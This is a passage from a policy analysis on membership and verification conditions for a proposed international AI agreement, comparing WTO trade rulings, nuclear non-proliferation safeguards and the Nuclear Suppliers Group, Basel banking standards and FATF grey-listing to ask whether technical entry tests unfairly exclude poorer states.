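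In the WTO's *United States – Standards for Reformulated and Conventional Gasoline* (1996), the Appellate Body accepted that foreign refiners' data was to some degree difficult to verify, but not that this justified treating those refiners differently. Governments routinely check foreign data in other areas. In cases about goods sold below cost, for example, American officials used a foreign company's figures unless it withheld them or nobody could verify them, and they could have done the same with refineries. There was no evidence that the United States had seriously tried to arrange cooperation with Venezuela and Brazil. It had also counted the cost of the stricter baseline for its own refiners but ignored the cost for foreign ones. The judges found both unjustifiable discrimination and a disguised restriction. They held that a disguised restriction need not be a concealed measure and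 can include unjustified discrimination carried out under cover of a legitimate exception, so there is no need to prove a secret motive.

By the same reasoning, members of an AI agreement who say they cannot verify what happens in an applicant's data centres should first have asked for access. If the applicant refuses, the members' case becomes much stronger.

In 2007 the Appellate Body ruled on Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres. Brazil had a good health reason for the ban, because waste tyres collect water in which mosquitoes breed and can burn for a long time. But it exempted its partners in the trade bloc Mercosur after a tribunal of the bloc ruled against the ban. Although Brazil was obeying a legal decision, it lost on this point because the exemption had nothing to do with mosquitoes or fires. The judges also recognised that an alternative may not be really available to a country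 that cannot afford the costly or advanced technology it requires. A drafter therefore cannot dismiss a poor applicant's difficulties by naming a substitute that only rich states could run.

### Five questions

The rulings and the SPS clauses suggest five questions to ask about any technical requirement:

1. Does the requirement serve the stated aim, including in the places where it excludes someone?
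2. Does it accept other means to the same result?
3. Do the members apply it alike to friends, rivals and themselves?
4. Did they offer time and help evenly?
5. Was a less exclusive option available that would have worked about as well?

The WTO has no such checklist, and its judges weigh the facts of each case. Giving applicants written reasons also makes the questions easier to answer, because without them a rejected state cannot tell whether an ally passed with the same record.

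Suppose the founders of an AI agreement want to stop developers from releasing dangerous models. Under their first draft, a state can join only if it has spent two years running a national institute for testing advanced AI models, with staff and equipment equivalent to those of the founders' institutes.

Testing models serves the aim, but an applicant with no developers of large models in its territory would have to build an institute with nothing to test. Even the shrimp rule exempted countries without turtles. The draft also requires a national institute, so a small state that relied on a neighbour's excellent laboratory would fail. The two-year rule is worded the same for every state, but the founders will never have to wait because they already have institutes. If a founder later halves its institute's budget and keeps its seat, the draft also fails the third question.

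A second draft could require each state to have competent testers examine every model above an agreed size trained on its territory before release. The state may use its own institute, one it shares with other states, or testers employed by the agreement. Members must accept any arrangement the state shows to be as effective at finding the listed dangers. The same duty binds the founders. A state that lacks testers can join at once and receive help on the same terms as others, but its companies may not release such models until somebody has tested them. An applicant that fails gets written reasons and can appeal.

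This wording would probably pass. It leaves a government free to build its own institute if it does not want foreigners to examine its companies' models. It also handles timing better than a simple grace period, because founders who fear a catastrophe could refuse any delay in testing, and the second draft delays only the release of the models.

"As effective" is hard to apply because nobody can measure an AI testing laboratory as simply as inspectors can count the turtles in a net. Members who cannot measure effectiveness may, in good faith, judge the applicant's institute by how closely it resembles their own. They could reduce this problem by giving the applicant's testers and the founders' testers the same models with known faults and counting how many faults each group finds. That would not show how well either group finds dangers nobody has thought of.

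### Trade restrictions on uncertified states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* argues in an appendix that states could restrict trade in AI products and the hardware behind them with jurisdictions not certified by the organization it proposes, and that such restrictions are, at first sight, compatible with trade law. The argument relies on the exceptions for life, health and safety, and on the security exceptions, which let a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The paper assumes that international trade law covers AI, though a footnote says this is debatable given the lack of specific agreements.

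The appendix then applies a four-part necessity test from earlier WTO cases. Judges consider how important the protected interest is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. The appendix takes the importance of protecting people from AI risks as given. According to its analysis, this would weigh heavily in favour of a restriction, while the measure's contribution and the alternatives would depend on its design. The appendix concludes that the controls would probably pass if they were effective, because they would follow internationally agreed standards.

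That seems a reasonable reading of the necessity test, but the shrimp measure also passed the first stage of Article XX and then failed under the chapeau. Certifying whole jurisdictions could fail for the same reason. A company with excellent safety practices in an uncertified country would lose its buyers, as did trawlers that used excluder devices in uncertified waters. The members could answer that AI differs from shrimp because outsiders cannot confirm a company's practices without a trustworthy local regulator. After the gasoline ruling, they would need to show that they had tried to confirm those practices, for example by offering the company an outside audit.

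Under the SPS Agreement, a health measure that conforms to an international standard is presumed necessary. This reduces argument over whether the measure is needed, but it also gives considerable power to whoever writes the standard. If the AI organization's standards received similar deference, a poor state that had no say in drafting them would find it hard to challenge them later.

A government could avoid most of this by invoking the security exceptions. The GATT exception applies only in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. In a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held in 2019 that judges may check whether such an emergency exists but should leave governments wide discretion over how to respond. The United States maintains that each government decides for itself. Restrictions on AI chips would be an obvious candidate for a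 security defence, and if it succeeded, judges would not reach the five questions.

### Membership and the missing court

These rulings concern trade measures. WTO members already have a right to trade with each other, and a government that suspends that right under Article XX has to justify doing so. No state has a comparable right to join a new AI agreement. Even the WTO admits states on terms they negotiate with existing members, and no judge reviews whether each term is necessary. An excluded state could challenge an import ban that came with its exclusion, but probably not the exclusion itself. For membership conditions, the five questions can guide argument but have no legal force unless the founders write them into the agreement.

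Even in trade disputes, a losing government can now often escape a final ruling. The WTO has not guaranteed binding decisions with a right of appeal since 11 December 2019, according to the European Union in *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (EEAS, 2026). The Appellate Body has no members because the United States blocks appointments, which had failed 98 times by June 2026, according to Moroses (2026) in *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection Process Again*. In *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (USTR, 2026), the United States objected that dispute settlement was never meant to make new rules and had departed from the text that members agreed. Critics could say the same of the shrimp rulings, since Article XX does not mention phase-in periods or technology transfer.

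A government that loses before a panel, the first level of WTO judges, can leave the case unresolved by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that the United States did so in February 2026 over tax credits, at the same meeting where it blocked appointments to the body for the 95th time.

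Governments still bring cases and still defend their measures in the language of the chapeau. Brazil asked for a panel on additional American duties in November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). In the July statements, the EEAS text calls the EU's charge on carbon-intensive imports non-discriminatory and even-handed. But a poor state shut out of the AI trade in 2026 could win every legal argument before a panel and still have no way to make a powerful member comply.

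## Nuclear rules: what the treaty texts and membership records show

AI proposals often draw on the nuclear inspection system. The treaty behind that system, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), took effect in 1970 and does not require states to pass a test before joining. The demanding conditions came from a separate group of exporting countries. They govern who may buy nuclear technology and who may help write the rules for selling it.

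### Joining first, inspection afterwards

Under Article IX of the NPT, any state may accede at any time by depositing a document with the United States, Britain or Russia. The existing parties do not vote on whether to admit it, and no one examines its ministries first. A state without nuclear weapons promises not to make or acquire them and to accept safeguards, the IAEA's measures for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

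Article III.4 of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gave the founding parties 180 days from the treaty's entry into force to begin negotiating a safeguards (inspection) agreement. A state that joins later must begin by the day it deposits its ratification or accession document, and the agreement must take effect within eighteen months. The IAEA negotiates from a standard 1972 text, INFCIRC/153, which requires the state to set up a national system to account for nuclear material. The state must also send the agency an initial report listing all such material about a month after the agreement takes effect, and inspectors then check the list.

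States therefore don't need a national accounting system to become members, but they must set one up after joining. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA relies on national records where it can but verifies them independently. The quality of the national system helps determine how often inspectors come, so a government with poor records can expect more visits.

Some states have missed the deadlines by decades. Somalia has been a party since 1970, yet in June 2025 it still had no safeguards agreement, and neither did Guinea or Equatorial Guinea. According to Hiroshima Prefecture's annual survey of nuclear policy (2026), all three had only small amounts of nuclear material or no nuclear activities. Guinea and Somalia brought agreements into force in 2026 (EU, 2026), and neither was expelled in the meantime. Tolerating the delay probably did little harm, but it would have been much harder to defend if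 one of them had been building reactors.

Hiroshima Prefecture counts 191 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the end of 2025. The total includes North Korea, although the other parties have never agreed how to treat its 2003 withdrawal. Only four UN members are outside the treaty. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly does. The fourth, South Sudan, is one of the world's poorest countries. It became independent in 2011, has no nuclear weapons, and could join without hiring an inspector.

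Pooled inspection through the IAEA spares members the expense of running their own verification programmes, which few could afford. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also helps governments improve their national accounting of nuclear material through its COMPASS initiative, which had completed its first regular cycle by November 2026.

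Inspectors spend more effort on some countries than on others. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that agency staff list the routes a state could take to obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting fuel from a declared reactor or building a secret enrichment plant. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Staff then estimate how long each route would take. A route of two years or less counts as "near term", and one of five years or more as "long term". Inspectors check shorter routes and more sensitive materials more often.

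Unlike an entry test, which favours states with technical capacity, this method subjects them to more scrutiny. The agency says it can differentiate between countries in this way without discriminating, because its staff follow the same procedure for each. But by June 2025 it had applied the refined procedure to only 45 states, all of which had already accepted its strongest inspection powers and satisfied it that they were hiding nothing. It is therefore not yet clear how even-handed the procedure is with less cooperative governments.

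### Lighter duties for states with little to inspect

Most countries have no reactor and very little nuclear material. Since the 1970s the IAEA has offered them a Small Quantities Protocol (SQP), an addition to the safeguards agreement that suspends most of the agreement's detailed duties. A state qualified for the original version if it had no nuclear material in a facility and its holdings were below set limits, such as ten tonnes of natural uranium.

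The original version suspended a state's duty to send the initial report and the IAEA's right to carry out verification there. The agency therefore had to trust a government's statement that it had almost nothing to inspect, and because of that statement it could not check. According to the IAEA, its Board of Governors decided in 2005 that this was a weakness in the system and approved a new text.

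| | Original protocol | Revised protocol (2005) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial report on nuclear material | Suspended | Required |
| IAEA inspections | Suspended | Allowed |
| Notice of a new nuclear facility | Six months before material arrives | As soon as the state decides to build |
| Open to a state already planning a facility | Yes | No |

According to the IAEA, 86 states had the revised protocol on 30 June 2025 and 13 still had the original. These 99 states, more than half of the 191 with safeguards agreements, have reduced duties.

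The agency no longer draws any conclusion about the 13, and *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, urged those that remained to amend or give up their protocols. They are still parties to the NPT, and the IAEA offers them help with the change, which takes only an exchange of letters. Zambia, Mongolia and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines all amended theirs in the year to June 2025. The others are very unlikely to lack the capacity to exchange letters, though some may lack an official with time to prepare for what follows.

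The IAEA can report that it has reached no conclusion, so it need not presume a violation when a weak state's information is missing. In Ukraine, where Russia's war has kept inspectors from some previously declared material, the agency withheld its broadest assurance for 2025 but found no indication of a proliferation concern, according to the EU.

The strongest argument against generous exemptions is the case of Saudi Arabia, a rich country. It brought its safeguards agreement into force in 2009 with an original SQP, then began developing a nuclear programme. It could keep the protocol because it had not yet started its first reactor, even though Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had said for years that the kingdom would develop nuclear weapons if Iran did. The IAEA had demanded a change for years, according to *Saudi Arabia Says It Plans Tougher IAEA Checks on Its Nuclear Activities*, a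 Reuters report carried by The Algemeiner. The protocol ended on 31 December 2024, according to the IAEA's *An agreement by Exchange of Letters with the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* (2025), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, attributes the change to Saudi plans for nuclear energy.

For fifteen years, an exemption meant for countries with nothing to inspect also covered a wealthy government with growing nuclear ambitions. The revised protocol ends the exemption when a state decides to build a nuclear facility. An AI agreement with lighter duties for countries with few chips could end them when someone there plans a large data centre. It would also need to require the initial report, because otherwise nobody could confirm that a country had few chips.

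### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material it declared. After the Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret programme, part of which was in buildings on a site they already knew. Iraq's officials could account for the material they chose to declare, so Iraq would have passed an entry test of administrative capacity.

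Carlson (2026) explains in *Nuclear Safeguards Must Be Strengthened, Not Compromised* that the discovery led to the Additional Protocol. The IAEA approved the model text in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must tell the agency about related activities, such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors may visit many more places, often at a day's notice, and take environmental samples.

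Without the protocol, the IAEA can normally confirm only that declared material has stayed in peaceful use. The protocol allows the agency to eventually conclude that there is also no sign of undeclared material or activities, which it calls the "broader conclusion". The EU reports that 75 states had this assurance for 2025, while another 63 were still being evaluated. If the NPT had required the broader conclusion before accession, fewer than half of its parties would qualify today, and inspectors would have had no treaty right to gather the information needed to reach it.

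The NPT does not require the Additional Protocol. The Non-Aligned Movement, which includes most developing countries, has argued in its papers for NPT conferences that the protocol must remain voluntary and not be treated as a legal obligation. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out accepting additional restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on their own disarmament. The objection is that the bargain is uneven, because countries that gave up nuclear weapons in 1970 keep receiving new duties while those that kept them have not disarmed.

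Carlson replies that no country has a legitimate reason to refuse the protocol, and that a demand for weaker safeguards suggests a wish to keep the nuclear option open. The EU regards the protocol as part of the current verification standard. The best evidence for their side is Iraq, where inspectors under the older system missed what they most needed to find. Iraq is now a sponsor of *Strengthening the International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards* (2025), a United Nations working paper submitted mainly by European governments, but also by Mongolia and the United Arab Emirates.

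Lack of capacity does not explain much about which states have refused. Timor-Leste and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines brought protocols into force in the year to June 2025. Carlson names Saudi Arabia, Iran, Egypt and Syria among the holdouts. Of the 65 non-nuclear-weapon states with nuclear facilities, 55 have accepted. Brazil has not, though it has experienced regulators and a nuclear industry.

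Carlson's inference about motive seems too strong in Brazil's case. Brazil and Argentina run a joint agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends inspectors from each country to the other. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, it has carried out more than 3,600 inspections, over 350 of them unannounced. Admitting a neighbour's inspectors without warning shows at least some interest in being believed. ABACC is also a pooled inspection system that two developing countries built for themselves.

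Even broad inspection rights do little for verification if inspectors cannot use them. Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from 2016 and stopped in 2021, after the United States had left the accompanying nuclear deal. By June 2026 the agency had been unable for about a year to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, because it had no access to the sites attacked in June 2025 (IAEA, 2026). Iran has more nuclear specialists than most NPT members, so a lack of technical capacity does not explain this gap in verification.

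### Two classes of state

The NPT does treat its parties sharply unequally. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done. These states promise to negotiate toward disarmament but may keep their weapons in the meantime. They accept IAEA inspection only under voluntary agreements, at civilian facilities they offer, while every other party must accept inspection of all its nuclear material.

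Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to India's prime minister, attacked this arrangement in "Against Nuclear Apartheid", an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1998, shortly after India's nuclear tests. He argued that countries which relied on nuclear weapons for their own security had no principled basis for denying India the same protection. Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, reports that nuclear leaders in India and Pakistan see the treaty as discrimination by rich countries with technology against poor ones without it.

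Singh was right that the treaty is openly unequal, but its dividing line does not follow wealth closely. China, which was about as poor as India in 1967, was classed as a nuclear-weapon state, while West Germany, Japan and Canada were put in the class that must accept inspection. Some of those rich countries also complained. The United States and Britain offered to open civilian plants to inspectors partly because West Germany and others feared that inspection would put their own nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

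The treaty's distinction between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states also does not depend on how well a country can account for its nuclear material. India could not join as a nuclear-weapon state even with excellent accounting, while Somalia could join as a non-nuclear-weapon state with none. To join, India would have to give up its weapons, as South Africa did when it dismantled its small arsenal and joined in 1991. A critic may well think this requirement unfair, since five countries never had to meet it, but it is openly about disarmament rather than technical readiness.

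### The suppliers' club

Membership became difficult with the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. India called the explosion peaceful and, since it had never joined the NPT, had not violated that treaty. Seven exporting countries (Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany) then met in London to agree on common conditions for sales (Reitmann, 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

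The NSG's guidelines are voluntary. It now has 48 members, and they are no longer all rich countries. The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) lists Argentina, Brazil, China, Kazakhstan and Mexico as members, but South Africa is the only African state it lists.

In 2001 the group adopted five factors to consider when a state applies. They include the ability to supply the goods on the group's lists, a working system of export controls, and compliance with the NPT or an equivalent treaty. It is sensible for an exporters' group to ask that members be able to export, and controls that a member cannot enforce would be useless to the rest. But as a result, countries that only buy nuclear technology have no vote on the conditions of sale.

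Those conditions have been strict since 1992. Suppliers should sell reactors, fuel and other specialised items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it has IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. The Non-Aligned Movement objects that such controls interfere with Article IV of the NPT, which recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The objection is weak for ordinary reactors, because the NPT already required its non-nuclear-weapon parties to accept these safeguards. The states that the 1992 rule shut out were those that had stayed outside the NPT. Hibbs quotes a description of the group's work according to which almost all refused export licences involved countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

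### The exception for India

In 2008, under pressure from the United States, the NSG exempted India from its 1992 condition, although India still had nuclear weapons and kept part of its programme closed to inspectors. According to Hibbs, the United States wanted a strategic partner as a counterweight to China, and nuclear trade was part of the arrangement.

In return, India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, place the civilian plants under IAEA safeguards, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and bring its export controls into line with the group's. One can defend this exchange on the grounds that it put more facilities under inspection than continued isolation would have. But India did not meet the general rule, and the members waived it for India alone without publishing terms on which another country might earn the same treatment. The Carnegie Endowment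 (2016) found that the group's non-proliferation mission had remained unclear since that decision.

Pakistan received no exemption. The members had a serious reason to treat it differently, because Pakistan confirmed in 2004 that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in its nuclear programme, had passed enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. If the members had written down what a country outside the NPT must do to be trusted, Pakistan might still have fallen short, but it would have known which requirements it had not met.

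India and Pakistan both applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2016. India asked the group to judge it on its own record, while Pakistan, supported by China, wanted criteria that would apply to every country outside the NPT. Rafael Grossi, a former NSG chairman who now heads the IAEA, tried to draft such criteria, but one government objected on procedural grounds and others thought the draft favoured India. Because the group decides by consensus, a single member can block an applicant. Hibbs reports that several important suppliers did not want to admit either country in 2024, and that India's behaviour in three other export-control groups it had joined since 2016 had raised doubts.

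NPT membership cannot be strictly necessary for a seat in the NSG, since France helped found the group in 1975 but joined the treaty only in 1992. The 2001 factors also left room for flexibility. Biswas, writing for the Observer Research Foundation in India, reports that the United States circulated a paper on India's possible participation before the group's annual meeting in June 2011.

The 2008 exemption already gives India most of the trade benefits of membership. Hibbs counts Indian nuclear cooperation agreements with at least ten supplier countries. Membership would mainly add a say in which items to control and who may buy them. India is therefore better placed than many poor NPT members, which are also outside the group and have no one lobbying for an exemption for them.

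### Stricter terms for enrichment

The guidelines set stricter conditions for enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel. The 2003 version, circulated by the IAEA (2003), called only for suppliers to exercise restraint and to encourage shared plants in place of national ones. At the 2011 meeting that followed the American paper on India, the members replaced this general wording with a list of criteria.

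A buyer must belong to the NPT and comply with it, and must not be in serious breach of its safeguards agreement. It must follow the NSG's guidelines and report to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls. It must also make commitments on safety, physical security and resale. The NPT membership requirement still excludes India from this trade, despite the 2008 exemption.

Most of these criteria pass the trade-law test for disguised restrictions reasonably well. Poor states are most likely to struggle with the export-control condition, but Khan's network shows why a supplier would want it. A country that cannot stop its own companies from reselling centrifuges could spread the technology unintentionally. The condition applies to states that want an enrichment plant, not to those that only want to join the NPT. But a buyer has to follow guidelines that it may not have helped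 write.

Other clauses are less even-handed. Suppliers may consider "any relevant factors" at their national discretion, so a state can meet every listed criterion and still be refused. Suppliers are also expected to sell established enrichment equipment in a form that the buyer cannot copy, but partners in joint enrichment ventures may share the underlying technology among themselves. The restriction on copying makes some sense as a precaution, since each additional country able to build centrifuges is another possible source of a leak. It also protects the commercial position of the companies that already know how to build them.

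The guidelines also call for an Additional Protocol, but until a state brings one into force, they allow it to implement suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA instead, including a regional accounting arrangement approved by the agency's board. ABACC, the arrangement between Argentina and Brazil, qualifies, and both states belong to the NSG. The clause can look like a favour to two members, but it can also be read as a good example of accepting another means to the same end, because ABACC carries out real inspections. Its weakness is that the wording, "pending this", sets no deadline for the Protocol, so the substitute can become permanent.

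A recent American agreement may test whether suppliers hold friendly states to the rule. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia reached a nuclear cooperation agreement that, according to Carlson, allows enrichment without requiring the Additional Protocol. In its 2009 agreement with Washington, the United Arab Emirates accepted the protocol and gave up enrichment. The Saudi text was not public when Carlson wrote in August. As Carlson understood it, the two governments would spend two years studying whether enrichment made commercial sense, and would plan a joint programme if it did.

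The Express Tribune's *KSA mulls granting more powers to IAEA* (2026), a Reuters report from September, adds that the IAEA's chief expected Saudi Arabia to accept terms close to the protocol's on some points. If Saudi Arabia receives American enrichment technology before the protocol itself or an approved regional arrangement is in place, the United States will have departed from a guideline it helped to write. Iran will then have a good argument for refusing when Washington asks it to accept stricter inspections than Saudi Arabia does.

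Russia and China have also used the exceptions broadly. Russia supplied fuel to India after 1992, arguing that withholding it would create a safety risk. China has kept exporting reactors to Pakistan, claiming that the agreements predate the 1992 rule. According to Hibbs, many other members objected, but the sales went ahead. Poor countries outside the group have no comparable way to exempt themselves from a rule they oppose.

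### Evidence of motive

Hibbs cites declassified documents in which the State Department told its embassy in India, four years before the 1974 test, that developing a "peaceful" nuclear explosive amounted to developing a weapon. The fear of proliferation therefore predated 1975 and was not an excuse that suppliers invented to protect their markets. But the founders were also competitors, and a common list of conditions served their commercial interests too, because it prevented any of them from winning orders by asking for weaker safeguards.

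China's position on India is similar. A fair-minded member could demand criteria that apply to everyone, as China does, but the demand also delays a rival and helps Pakistan, which China encouraged to apply at the same time, according to participants whom Hibbs cites. American support for India can likewise be defended on principle while serving American interests.

Membership records don't include reasons, which limits what they can show. The NSG's rules keep its discussions confidential, and the group says publicly only that it is still considering applications. By late 2024, Jordan and Namibia had also applied, and both, unlike India and Pakistan, belong to the NPT. The group had made no membership decision since 2018. Jordan's and Namibia's applications may have stalled because of doubts about their export controls, because of the dispute over India, or because no powerful member was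 pressing for them, but the group has not publicly said which.

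## Financial standards: what the statistics show about who decides and who pays

More public data exist on international finance than on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which is confidential. Bank regulators answer surveys about which rules they use, central banks track money crossing borders, and the body that polices money laundering names countries that fall short. Economists have used these data to estimate what the standards cost countries that had little part in writing them. Fewer data exist on the exchange of tax information, which comes closest to an outright capacity test because a government must show that it can protect other countries' data before it receives any.

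### Banking rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the main international rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses. Central bank governors from the Group of Ten (G10) rich countries set it up at the end of 1974. It remained a rich-country body until 2009, when it admitted Brazil, China, India, South Africa and several other large emerging economies. It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. South Africa has the only African seat, and no low-income country has one.

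The Committee has no legal power over non-members, but most of them use its rules. In 2005, when it had 13 member countries, regulators in more than 120 countries were applying its first standard, Basel I (Jones and Zeitz, 2017, *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*). Basel II, agreed in 2004, let banks calculate some of their own risks. Basel III, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, required banks to hold more and better capital. The texts grew from 30 pages for Basel I to more than 600 for Basel III.

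Jones and Zeitz used surveys in which 100 jurisdictions outside the Committee reported which of ten parts of Basel II and eight parts of Basel III they had adopted. By 2015, 71 had adopted at least one part of Basel II and 41 at least one part of Basel III, but the averages were only 3.5 parts of Basel II and 1.3 of Basel III. Only 19 jurisdictions let banks use their own risk models, the hardest part of Basel II to supervise.

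The study also found that countries with at least one bank operating abroad had adopted about one more part of Basel II by 2008 than those without. Countries with larger financial sectors, measured by lending to the private sector, also adopted more, as did those with better regulators in general. But the number of supervisors per bank made no measurable difference. This casts doubt on counting officials as a way to measure a state's capacity, though the staffing data were poor. China reported 16,546 supervisors and New Zealand reported seven. In a separate survey, supervisors from developing countries named a shortage of skilled staff as their main obstacle.

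Regulators answered the survey voluntarily. The only checks on their answers were spot checks of national laws, which suggested that most were accurate. Regulators who had adopted the rules were probably more likely to reply, so the true adoption rates may be lower still. The regressions include only a few factors at a time, and they describe rules on paper, not what banks do.

### Why regulators copy rules that fit them poorly

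Much of Basel II relies on independent agencies to rate borrowers, but many poor countries have hardly any rated companies. Basel III includes a safeguard against credit booms that depends on forecasting them, which is especially hard in a fast-changing economy. Regulators who ignore these rules are not necessarily lax. More than a third of African regulators required more capital than either Basel II or Basel III did, according to research cited by Jones and Zeitz.

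Developing countries adopt the rules anyway partly to gain access to foreign markets. Under the Basel framework, a country that hosts a foreign bank should judge whether the bank's home supervisor is adequate, and compliance with Basel standards counts as evidence. A host that is not satisfied can require the bank to set up a separately capitalised subsidiary, which costs far more than a branch. Reputation also matters. According to a policy brief from the Global Solutions Initiative, politicians and regulators in developing countries adopt the standards partly to send a signal to investors, credit-rating agencies and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), even when the rules are poorly suited to local conditions.

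The brief draws on an Oxford project that combined the survey data with case studies of 11 countries, as *Mind the Gap* (2018) explains. Emily Jones published the case studies in *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020). Angola adopted rules that it barely enforced, largely so that foreign banks would keep dealing with Angolan banks. Ethiopia, which at the time admitted no foreign banks and had few dealings with them, stayed with Basel I. As in Gruber's account of trade blocs, a regulator may adopt the standard only because staying outside would be worse. Unlike the survey, the case studies show that two countries with the same rules on paper may have adopted them for different reasons and apply them very differently, though eleven cases cannot establish how common each motive is.

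The direct cost to banks seems to have been modest. In a 2011 World Bank survey of non-members, only 15% said that Basel II had significantly changed how much capital their banks held. The larger burden probably falls on supervisors, who have to adapt hundreds of pages of standards to banking systems they were not designed for. *Basel standards and developing countries* describes non-members as choosing the simpler methods and leaving the rest. That freedom makes Basel much less exclusionary than requirements that a country must meet in full.

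Unequal influence is easier to demonstrate. Jones and Zeitz (2019), in *Regulatory convergence in the financial periphery*, describe the Basel Committee's membership as following the hierarchy of the financial system, with the main financial centres inside and the periphery outside. Basel II also cut the capital required of the largest banks in member countries, in some cases by close to 30%, after those banks had pressed to use their own risk models. This shows that members served their own banks' interests, but not that they excluded poorer countries in order to do so. Even with a seat on the Committee, an official from Malawi might have had little effect on the rules.

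### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which some AI proposals take as a model, sets the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, and countries outside it can't simply choose the parts that suit them. It has 40 full members, mostly larger and wealthier countries, according to the trade publication AML Intelligence, but more than 200 countries undergo its reviews, according to RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing*. Most poorer countries belong only to regional bodies that work with the FATF. They can attend its plenary meetings through those bodies, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, which also cites critics who want them to have direct representation.

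Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) describe the review process in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* A team of about five legal, financial and police experts studies the country's laws and then visits for roughly ten working days. The plenary discusses the team's report at least 27 weeks after the visit, and in the meantime the team and the government argue over the draft. The plenary decides the final text. A country with serious weaknesses gets time to correct them. If it does not correct enough, it agrees to an action plan and goes on the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. The FATF also has a blacklist, which in late 2026 consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026).

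Grey-listing carries no official penalty. In its June 2026 statement, the FATF (2026) said it did not call for extra checks on customers from the listed countries and did not want banks to cut off whole classes of customers. Many banks still become more cautious. Their compliance software often sorts countries by risk, and a new FATF list can move a payment from automatic processing to a slow and expensive manual check. Some banks decide that a small market does not bring in enough business to justify these checks.

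Julia Morse, a political scientist, argued in a 2019 article that states comply mainly because of how banks and investors react to an FATF listing. The FATF supplies a credible judgement, banks and investors act on it, and governments change their laws to get the money back. Morse calls this market enforcement, and found that listing led more countries to make the financing of terrorism a crime. The FATF therefore doesn't need to vote for sanctions or defend them. But it doesn't control how severe the market's reaction is, and a country that depends on a handful of foreign banks may suffer more than one that has the same weaknesses but many banks to choose from.

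### What a listing costs

The best-known estimate comes from an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). Kida and Paetzold started with quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Missing data reduced the main sample to 81 countries, of which 28 had been grey-listed. A country in trouble may lose investors and be grey-listed for the same reason, so they used a machine-learning method to choose, from 2,842 candidate variables, those that best predicted either capital flows or a listing. They then estimated the effect of listing with those variables held constant.

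Capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP around the time of a listing, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3% to 4% of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter, the central estimate means $760 million less in inflows that quarter, or about 1.9% of a year's output.

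The size of the effect depends on the period chosen. The main estimate covers three quarters before the announcement and three after, but with only one quarter on either side, the fall shrinks to 4.8%. Quarters around a listing made up only about 0.7% of the observations, so a few unusual episodes could influence the result. However, it changed little when Kida and Paetzold rebalanced the sample in several ways. In a simpler comparison, inflows partly recovered after the first shock.

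Lagarda and Verastegui, of the Inter-American Development Bank, found a considerably smaller effect. Their data cover 86 countries, 45 of them listed at some point, and run to 2024 for some types of flow. Inflows through banks and in the wider capital accounts fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. To separate the effect of the list from that of bad news investors already knew, they also looked for a sudden break on the date of publication, and found one of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. After a country left the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned, possibly because banks that have closed a relationship are slow to reopen it.

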